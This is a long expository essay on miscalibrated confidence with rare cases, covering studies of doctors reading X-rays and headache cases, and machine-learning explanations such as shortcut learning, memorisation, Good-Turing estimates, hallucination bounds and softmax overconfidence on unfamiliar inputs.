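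Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion led a study of doctors' confidence when reading difficult X-rays. The study was published in the journal *Radiology* and is described by Gueta (2026) in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet. The participants were 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians. After three practice images, they judged whether bone X-rays from a set of 48 showed a tumour or normal bone. The researchers analysed 2,806 decisions. On the hardest images, participants were right about 37% of the time and about 80% confident.

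With two possible answers, a coin would be right about half the time. At 37%, participants did worse than that, so the hardest images must have done more than leave them unsure. Something in the images, or in what people expected to see, favoured the wrong answer. (If the researchers ranked difficulty by how many people went wrong, chance errors would also make the hardest images look a little harder than they are.)

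Koriat's account fits this only partly. It explains why people can be confident in wrong answers, but when they split 63% to 37%, one might expect them to feel less than 80% sure. Perhaps an orthopaedist and a paediatrician draw on different sets of considerations, so each can find strong agreement within their own set and still reach a different answer from the other.

The 37% and 80% figures cover all participants, almost two-thirds of whom were not radiologists, so they can't show whether radiologists' confidence gave more warning than other doctors' did. The answer matters because, as Gueta explains, doctors rely on their confidence when they decide whether to close a case, order another test or ask a senior colleague.

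An earlier American study found an even larger gap between easy and hard cases. Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 general physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional diagnostic tests.

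### Whether doctors are really overconfident

In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) question how researchers have measured doctors' overconfidence. Most earlier studies used fewer than ten cases, and the cases often differed from ordinary practice in content, difficulty and frequency. Most also measured only the average gap between confidence and accuracy, not whether doctors were more confident when they were right.

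The choice of test cases can by itself make people look overconfident, as Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued about general knowledge tests in 1991. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients with a certain set of symptoms, and has learned to be 80% confident about them. If a researcher tests her only on patients whose symptoms are misleading, the doctor will look badly overconfident, although her confidence matches her accuracy on the patients she normally sees.

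This objection is a good one against the claim that doctors are overconfident in general, and it applies to Meyer's four cases. It is a much weaker defense of confidence as a warning sign, because patients with misleading symptoms also exist outside experiments, and they probably include people with a rare disease that looks like a common one.

Lakhlifi and colleagues tried to build a fairer test by writing 60 short descriptions of patients with headaches, following official guidelines. Half contained at least one "red flag", such as fever or a sudden onset, and therefore needed urgent investigation. Fifty-two French doctors judged whether each case was urgent, then marked their confidence on an unnumbered line from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

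The doctors were right 78.6% of the time but their confidence averaged 87.5%, so they were overconfident by about 9 percentage points. They were also somewhat more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of average confidence after each kind of answer.

| The case was | Doctor said "urgent" | Doctor said "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|
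| **Urgent** | 89.0% (right) | 84.2% (wrong) |
| **Not urgent** | 81.7% (wrong) | 87.7% (right) |

Doctors who missed an urgent case were 84% confident on average, only about 3 or 4 percentage points less than when they correctly sent someone home. A hospital could hardly use such a small difference to decide which cases need a second opinion. Lakhlifi and colleagues ask whether the difference is large enough to change what doctors do.

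The study also found the same pattern as with the hard bone radiographs, in which accuracy fell without a matching fall in confidence. For a typical case with a single red flag, the least obvious kind of emergency, 58% of doctors were right, compared with about 87% for cases with none or with two or more. Their confidence did not detectably change with the number of red flags, even though the experiment was designed to avoid exaggerating overconfidence.

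Lakhlifi and colleagues report one contrary result. At the end, the doctors estimated what share of cases they had judged correctly, and the typical doctor's estimate was 10 points too low. But the published numbers are inconsistent. At least three-quarters of the doctors reportedly estimated 83.3% or more, while three-quarters had an actual accuracy of 83.3% or less. If both were true, at least half of the doctors could not have underestimated themselves. Gigerenzer's group independently found that overconfidence tended to disappear when people estimated how many answers they had got right, but this preprint adds little support for that idea until someone corrects its numbers.

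### Experts and beginners

If people based their confidence mainly on their own record, more experienced people should have more appropriate confidence. The headache study found no effect of seniority on confidence or on resolution, but this is weak evidence because the study had between 15 and 19 doctors in each specialty.

The paper's comparison of specialties bears more directly on whether experience can change what doctors notice without changing their confidence. Out of 30 urgent cases, neurologists missed 4.3 on average and general practitioners missed 10.6. The neurologists also raised more false alarms, 6.8 compared with 2.8. Most of the difference was in the criterion, the threshold for calling a case urgent, which was −0.16 for neurologists and 0.50 for general practitioners. The groups did not differ significantly in d′, which measures the ability to tell urgent cases from non-urgent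 ones, or in average confidence. Neurologists, who probably see more dangerous headaches, were therefore much more willing to call a case urgent without being detectably more or less sure of their answers. But they also differ from general practitioners in training and workplace, and the study did not follow the same doctors over time.

The more accurate doctors in this study were about as confident as the others, but less overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence was −0.69. This doesn't show that the more accurate doctors judged themselves better, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises even when confidence stays the same. With the amount of variation in this group, a correlation of about −0.7 is what one would get if confidence had no relation to accuracy.

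Researchers at Tsinghua University found a similar lack of difference outside medicine. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals, and 174 junior researchers, to read short descriptions of research ideas from published articles and guess which of four tiers of journal had published each one.

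| | Experts | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (25% by chance) | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Familiarity with the topic, out of 5 | 3.15 | 2.81 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| Confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |

The experts were more familiar with the topics than the juniors and slightly more accurate, but almost exactly as confident. Neither the experts' confidence nor their familiarity predicted whether they were right (the correlations were 0.056 and 0.013). The juniors' confidence predicted correctness only very weakly (a correlation of 0.095).

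This doesn't show that experts knew their own limits less well than juniors did. The experts gave only 384 ratings, compared with the juniors' 2,530, and in a sample that small a correlation as weak as the juniors' would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. The target, journal prestige, is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, and the descriptions left out the methods and results that an editor would normally read.

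### The missing-feedback argument

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert judgement, argued that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. They warned that an expert's confidence does not show whether these conditions hold.

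The research-ideas task shows why both conditions matter. Gong and colleagues trained a small language model on 4,479 short descriptions labelled with the right tier, and it scored 59.2%. The descriptions therefore contain cues to where an article will appear, even though the editors did poorly. Few editors will ever have read thousands of such descriptions with the right tier given.

For rare cases, the second condition leads to an argument that experience can improve noticing and leave confidence alone:

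1. Practice trains people to recognise what they practise on.
2. Confidence becomes more accurate only when people find out which of their answers were wrong.
3. People who miss a rare case seldom find out.

If all three are true, a radiologist could get better at spotting a rare type of tumour and still be as confident as before when she misses one.

There is good evidence that practice improves recognition. Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) found that web-based practice improved radiology trainees' reading of children's bone X-rays. But the skill can be narrow, as it partly was for the people who practised finding knives in luggage. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that radiologists could not easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones, despite years of experience looking for disease.

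Confidence can change without feedback. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes a study in which radiologists became more confident after receiving annotated AI advice, although their accuracy did not improve significantly. Familiarity and ease should have similar effects, so a radiologist's confidence may well rise as common cases become routine. Feedback lets her check whether that confidence is deserved.

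Even this weaker claim has exceptions. Fleming and Lau's reasoning implies that resolution should rise with d′ even without feedback. In the headache study, more accurate doctors had somewhat better resolution, with a correlation of 0.29. People can also sense some of their own errors, as when Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers slowed down after missing a tool.

*Improving the Relationship Between Confidence and Competence* (2022), a review written for radiology teachers, recommends feedback, including access to later scans, laboratory results and patients' outcomes. It also says that becoming more competent, for instance by specialising, can make a doctor's confidence more appropriate.

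The best evidence that people can learn to monitor their certainty comes from beginners. In *Accuracy of self-monitoring during learning of radiograph interpretation* (Pusic, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2015), medical students classified 50 ankle X-rays as normal or fractured. For each X-ray, they said whether they were "definitely" or "probably" right and received immediate feedback. They took a 20-case test straight afterwards and another two weeks later.

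The students' odds of being correct were 1.63 times as high when they answered "definitely" as when they answered "probably". Over the two weeks, accuracy fell from 59% to 53%, while the share of "definitely" answers went from 17.6% to 19.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. So the students forgot some of what they had learned without becoming less sure. The link between certainty and accuracy also weakened. If the 1.63 refers to the first test, the model implies a ratio of about 1.2 on the second. Only 115 of the 988 students whom the researchers approached finished both tests, and those who did may have been unusually motivated.

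Mammography gives a rough idea of how often experts learn about their misses. In the clinic, Evans and colleagues measured a miss rate of 30% for cancers and a false alarm rate of 20% for healthy cases. At those rates and the service's normal prevalence of 0.3%, a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms would find 21 cancers, miss 9, and raise 1,994 false alarms. Everyone she flags goes on to further tests, so she could learn within weeks whether she was right about all 2,015 of them. The 9 missed cancers are among the 7,985 women she cleared, and may come to light years later, perhaps at another hospital. If she hears about a third of them, she learns of three misses.

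Kahneman illustrated this problem in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) by contrasting radiologists with anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of their decisions quickly. Some hospitals do collect missed cancers and show them to their radiologists, so the third premise describes common working conditions rather than something inherent in the job.

Complete feedback would not fully solve the problem either. If the mammographer learned the outcome for every woman she cleared, she would find that she had been right 99.9% of the time. She could then reasonably be 99.9% confident whenever she cleared someone. That confidence would be well calibrated across all cleared mammograms, but it would be no lower for the nine she got wrong. To do better, she would need to see those nine together and find something that distinguishes them from the other 7,976.

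The argument also leaves unclear how a radiologist learns to recognise tumours if she never finds out about the ones she misses. She can learn from textbooks and teaching files, or from tumours that a colleague caught. These examples show her what a tumour looks like, but not which ones she would have missed or how sure she would have been. This kind of experience is the most likely to improve noticing without correcting confidence. Practice like the ankle course, where students had to give an answer and say how certain they were before seeing the result, gives people a chance to correct both.

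## Why models learn rare cases badly

In ordinary supervised training, people label every example, including the rare ones. Missing feedback therefore can't explain why an image classifier overlooks tumours, though it may explain why a radiologist stays confident about the ones she overlooks. The first problem is how training adds up the model's mistakes.

### Training on the average

A network learns in small steps. At each step, it processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss gives each answer a penalty. The less probability the network gave to the right answer, the larger the penalty. The training program then adjusts the network's internal settings to lower the average penalty.

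If a share p_g of the examples belongs to group g, and the average loss within that group is L_g, the overall loss is

L = Σ p_g L_g

So each group affects the average loss in proportion to how common it is. In the earlier set of 10,000 radiographs, 0.5% showed a rare tumour. Suppose an adjustment to the model lowers the loss on each ordinary film by 0.001 and raises it on each tumour film by 0.1. The ordinary films lower the average loss by 0.000995, and the tumour films raise it by only 0.0005. The average falls, so training favours the adjustment, even though the loss rises a hundred times as much on each tumour film as it falls on each ordinary one.

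Also, if the program draws 32 films at each training step, about 85% of the steps include no tumours.

This explanation assumes that the network has to accept more errors on one group to make fewer on another. Many modern networks are large enough to fit every training example, including the rare ones, so they don't face this tradeoff. They can still do badly on new rare cases, often because they rely on shortcuts.

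### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on common cases but not on rare ones. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with a shortcut by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could classify most of the birds from the background alone.

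The researchers trained some networks to reduce the average loss and others to reduce the loss on whichever group was doing worst. The four groups were the combinations of bird and background. They also tried a strong penalty on large internal weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every training image.

| What training reduced | Weight penalty | Accuracy on all new images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
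|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Worst group's loss | Standard | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Average loss | Strong | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst group's loss | Strong | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

The two rows with a strong penalty are good evidence that averaging does harm. Only the training goal changed, not the images, yet accuracy on the worst group rose from 21.3% to 84.6%. Overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, so it would not have revealed the size of this improvement.

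The first row needs another explanation, because that network got every training image right but still got 40% of new images in its worst group wrong. It had fitted the few exceptions in the training set without learning something that would carry over to similar images. Changing the training goal doesn't reliably fix this. On a second dataset, about celebrities' hair colour, networks with the standard penalty got 41.1% of the worst group right whichever goal the researchers used.

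### Hidden subgroups

Sagawa and colleagues knew which group each training image belonged to. Hospital datasets usually have coarser labels, and a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for when a class contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and the model may do badly on some of them.

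Their most worrying example is a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The researchers measured how well the classifier distinguished each group from other X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The classifier was using the drain as a shortcut. This is dangerous because patients with a drain are already being treated, while the ones it is more likely to miss may still need treatment.

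A rare subgroup with an obvious sign can be easier to learn than a common one with faint signs and poor labels. In another of their datasets, of limb X-rays, metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases and degenerative joint disease in 43%. The classifier scored 0.98 on the hardware and 0.76 on the joint disease. Metal is easy to see, whereas joint disease is subtle, and the original labels had missed 40% of cases.

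Developers can't always find the subgroups a model handles badly by checking its results by age, sex or hospital. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image.

### A jaw-lesion system and its ten tumours

A model can achieve a respectable overall score while failing completely on a rare class. *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) describes an example from a recent dental study in *BMC Oral Health*. The researchers trained two networks on panoramic X-rays of the jaw, using laboratory examination of tissue to establish the correct diagnoses. One network classified the lesion as an abscess, a cyst or a tumour, and the other also outlined it.

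The classifier was 96.4% accurate on its training images and 71.1% accurate on 90 held-out cases. It recognised 87.5% of abscesses, 72.5% of cysts and none of the tumours. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours.

With only ten tumours, a classifier that could recognise a quarter of all jaw tumours would still miss every one about 6% of the time. The result shows that this classifier was poor at detecting tumours, but its true detection rate may not be zero.

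The headline claim that the system missed every tumour is also true only of the classifier. The second network located 60% of the tumours and named 30% of them correctly. It located only 37.5% of the cysts and named 32.5% of them correctly. It was about as bad at naming cysts as tumours, so its results are weak support for Yesil's argument that the fault must lie in the data because both networks failed on the same disease.

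Scarcity is still a plausible cause of the classifier's failure. *Segmentation-Based Multi-Class Detection and Radiographic Charting of Periodontal and Restorative Conditions*, another dental study, found that most errors on its least frequent classes were misses. But rare lesions may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. To find out whether scarcity causes the errors, researchers need to remove training examples of a class that a model already recognises, retrain it, and check whether it gets worse at recognising that class.

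### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with a weather model, FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but has never been recorded. FourCastNet learns from past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it repeats this step to make longer forecasts.

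The researchers made five training sets from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. The first was the full reconstruction. The second left out every moment when air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the third set left out the same number of other moments, chosen at random. The fourth and fifth each left out the strong storms of one ocean. The researchers trained five networks on each set, 25 in all.

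They then tested the networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hPa.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping the strong storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in one ocean only | In that ocean, worse than with nothing removed but much better than with all strong storms removed |

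In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on complete data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. These networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and Sun and colleagues note that nothing in the forecast indicated it was wrong.

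The networks trained after a random cut had lost just as much data, so the amount of data can't explain the failure. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on weaker storms and on ordinary weather worldwide, so the usual overall scores would not have revealed the problem.

The experiment also suggests that a model may cope with an event that is new to a region if it has learned from something physically similar elsewhere. The reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hPa, but these didn't help, because they get their energy in a different way and their winds and pressures are related differently. Strong tropical storms from another ocean were more useful. A model trained without the strong storms of the western Pacific still matched the complete version on 3 of the 13 storms it was tested on there.

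Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, and only on cyclones, but they expect other weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. One model, FGN, predicted storm positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

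Newer models predict storm tracks better, but that doesn't show they can extrapolate to storms stronger than any they have seen. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare, and even the FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the one trained on all the data. Rarity also isn't the only possible reason the predicted winds are too weak. The reconstruction these models learned from underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found signs of its influence even in models that had later trained on other data. They didn't remove storms and retrain, so their study doesn't repeat the FourCastNet experiment.

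### Why it can pay to memorise one example

A model trained on long-tailed data more often has one or two examples of a rare case than none, and it isn't obvious what it should learn from them. A single odd example might be an error or a fluke, and statisticians have traditionally advised against fitting such points too closely.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model needs to fit them anyway. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, each from various angles and in various surroundings. In a dataset of n examples, some of these subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such an example, a singleton, could have come from either of two kinds of subpopulation:

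- **Atypical.** About one case in n belongs to it. More will probably turn up later, so learning the example's label is useful.
- **Outlier.** It is far rarer than that. The model will probably never meet another, so learning the label gains almost nothing.

It is impossible to tell from a single training example whether similar cases will appear again. A model that ignores every example that is the only one of its kind will miss those that do recur, and in long-tailed data these make up a noticeable share of future cases. To get close to the lowest possible error, the model has to learn all the one-off examples, including those that turn out to be useless.

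"Memorise" has an exact meaning here. For a training example i, it is

memorisation = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data. Feldman's main result, in its simplest form, is

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

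The factor τ is the expected share of future cases from a subpopulation seen once. Feldman calculates it for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and the error of a model that doesn't fit the singletons is about 7 percentage points higher.

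The basic version of this theory assumes that the labels are correct and that the model can't work out a singleton's label from the other examples. It also assumes what Feldman calls coupling, meaning that learning one member of a subpopulation carries over to the rest. Weak coupling might explain why the first bird network did badly on new waterbirds on land after fitting all 56 in its training data. Feldman's argument also fits a result from Sagawa and colleagues. When they trained on average loss with a penalty strong enough to stop the network from fitting every training example, overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, while accuracy on the worst group fell by almost 39 points.

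More evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can learn from any one person's data. In one case Feldman cites, such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. But these methods also add random noise, so reduced memorising may explain only part of the loss.

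Later papers differ on how far this idea extends. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how well a later proof about singletons applies to typical datasets.

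### How often the next case will be new

Singletons are also useful for estimating how much a dataset has missed. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

If a hospital has recorded 1,000 cases and 60 diagnoses appear once each, about 6% of new cases will have a diagnosis that isn't in the records.

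We can estimate how often unseen diagnoses occur from the cases already seen. Exactly 60 of the 1,000 cases, the singletons, have a diagnosis that appears in none of the other 999. So 6% of the cases would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next patient is in much the same position relative to the 1,000 cases as each case is to the other 999, so the chance that their diagnosis will be new is also about 6%.

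In symbols, let p_i be the share of all cases that have diagnosis i. After N cases, the expected number of singletons divided by N is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1)

and the expected chance that the next case has an unseen diagnosis is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N

The two differ only by one extra factor of (1 − p_i), which is close to 1 for any rare diagnosis.

The method works only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the hospital opens a cancer centre next month, its existing records will no longer give a good estimate. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing diagnoses.

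The share of singletons explains Feldman's 15%. If 17% of the training examples are singletons, about 17% of new cases come from subpopulations absent from the training data. With ten equally common classes, a guess on one of these cases is wrong nine times out of ten, and nine-tenths of 17% is about 15%.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A language model faces the same problem with facts that it can't work out from anything else, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good-Turing estimate to show how often a model can be expected to get these facts wrong. The estimate applies to base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not been further trained to answer questions.

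Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in a fresh sample of similar text would be about people whose birthdays do not appear in the training text. A base model that imitates its text well will state birthdays about as often as the text does, including for those people. Nearly all of these statements will be wrong, because the model can only guess among 365 dates. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

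The model may have perfectly memorised the birthdays of people who appear only once in its training data. These singletons matter only because they show how many other people never appear there.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. The number m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives fairly probable answers and how often those same answers occur in the training text.

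The third term makes the bound much weaker for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and less than 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the argument, also shows that the lower bound on the error rate cannot be raised much in general, because an algorithm that memorises its training facts and invents others at the right rate makes errors at close to the Good-Turing rate.

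Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors. Real text has plenty, which they would expect to make a model worse. They also assume that each question has one right answer, written in one way, and that the questions put to the model are as likely to be about any given person as the questions in its training data. Their strongest assumption about the world is that each answer is random and independent of the others. This suits birthdays but not, for example, a person's native language, which one can often guess from their country.

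Calibration is the theorem's easiest assumption for a developer to break. A model that answers "I don't know" about every person missing from its training data makes no errors, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it no longer matches how often the text gives an answer. So the theorem doesn't show that every language model must make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because tests reward guessing. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

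Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when more of its training documents mentioned the people or things in both the question and its answer. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), they found evidence that this link was causal as well as a correlation. *CoLoTa* extends the problem from recalling obscure facts to commonsense reasoning about obscure things.

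Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few documents in their training data covered. Letting a model look up documents made it rely less on what it had memorised.

Models have improved greatly since then, so the old estimate is a poor guide to how well they do now. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that larger scale has raised average performance, but failures on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. It also describes those failures as poorly characterised, so it is uncertain how much of the gap the newest models have closed.

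## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Errors on unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if a classifier's confidence always fell with its accuracy. Softmax can't guarantee this because it only compares the known classes with one another. A digit reader must divide a total probability of 100% among its ten digits, even when the input is a photograph of a shoe.

Ordinary training doesn't fix this. Every training example belongs to one of the ten classes, so the network learns to split its probability between two classes when an image resembles both, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. It gets no practice with images that belong to none of the classes, such as a shoe. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) points out that ordinary networks confidently place unknown things in known classes. A developer can add an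 eleventh output for "none of these", but that output needs training examples too, and no collection covers everything that isn't a digit.

Two well-known results seem to conflict on how confident the network will be about the shoe. One is a proof that confidence approaches 100% as inputs become more extreme, and the other is a set of experiments in which predictions became more cautious as inputs became less familiar.

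### Confidence at the extremes

The proof comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It covers networks whose units use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The function's graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A network of these units therefore divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

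Take an image x, multiply all its pixel values by a number α, and keep increasing α. The image moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the image must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for class k is

ℓ_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The constant a_k stays the same while the other term grows with α, so the class with the largest v_k · x gets further and further ahead, and the confidence in that class approaches 100%.

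If a classifier has two classes and no constant term, and one class's score for an image is 2 higher than the other's, that class's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Multiplying the image's pixel values by 5 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%, although the brighter image contains no more evidence about its class than the original did.

The proof holds for almost any starting image. It fails only if two classes have exactly the same v_k in the final region or if the leading classes tie. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. By contrast, Hein and colleagues also proved that in a radial basis function network, whose logits fade to zero far from the training examples, the classes end up with nearly equal probabilities.

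The researchers tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When they trained networks to have low confidence on noise, the median multiplier for digits rose to about 3 quadrillion, but a large enough multiplier still always made the network 99.9% confident.

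### Drifting back to an average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and then changed the inputs, for example by blurring faces or replacing photographs with sketches. The more easily a separate model could tell the changed inputs from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to one constant answer.

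That constant was roughly the best answer possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to signals shrinking inside the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signals by its weights and adds constants called biases. Training aligns the weights with patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signals shrink as they pass through the layers, until the biases largely determine the output. The researchers calculated what the biases would produce on their own and found that it was close to the average answer.

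They also found exceptions. Adversarial inputs, altered on purpose to fool a network, produced larger signals and predictions further from the average. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a network that estimated people's ages. Its estimates rose as the researchers added noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The set of Amazon reviews is weaker evidence than the other seven datasets because the researchers kept only the shifted examples that had been misclassified. Wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence even on familiar data, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the average.

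Drifting towards the average answer on an unfamiliar input can also make a network very confident that a rare target is absent. In the earlier set of 10,000 radiographs, 0.5% showed a rare tumour. If a network trained on those films fell back on the average answer for an unfamiliar one, it would give "no tumour" a probability of 99.5%.

### How both results can be true

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the two results use different meanings of "far". In the proof, an input gets far from the training data by growing without limit. Real images can't do this because pixels have a maximum brightness. A photograph of a shoe is far from a set of digits because it has a different pattern, even though its pixel values can be ordinary.

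Leaving out the biases, the logit for class k is

ℓ_k = |w_k| × |z| × cos θ_k

Here z is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer, and |z| is their overall strength. The weights for class k are w_k, and cos θ_k measures how well the pattern of features matches them. Making an image brighter and brighter eventually increases |z|. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, a poorer match, or both, and in the networks they studied this usually lowered confidence.

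Even when brightness is limited to the valid range, a network can be confident about a noise image, though few people will ever upload one. When Hein and colleagues cut their brightened noise images back to the valid range of pixel values, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

In practice, confidence can also fall too little to warn of an unfamiliar input. In the two-class example, halving a lead of 10 lowers confidence only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The table shows the average confidence that Hein and colleagues measured for ordinary networks on real images.

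| Training images | Confidence on similar new images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Clothing | 65.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | Animals and vehicles | 73.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 94.9% | House numbers | 80.0% |
| Animals and vehicles | 94.9% | Classrooms | 73.8% |

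Confidence fell by 15 to 34 percentage points, while accuracy fell to zero, unless we count the digit reader as correct when it reads the letter O as a zero. Averages also hide the worst cases. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still make a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly out-of-distribution inputs.

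Softmax confidence still carries some information about unfamiliarity. Pearce and colleagues note that in published tests of telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, it scores between 75% and 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Researchers have often come close to saying it carries none, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a list of such statements.

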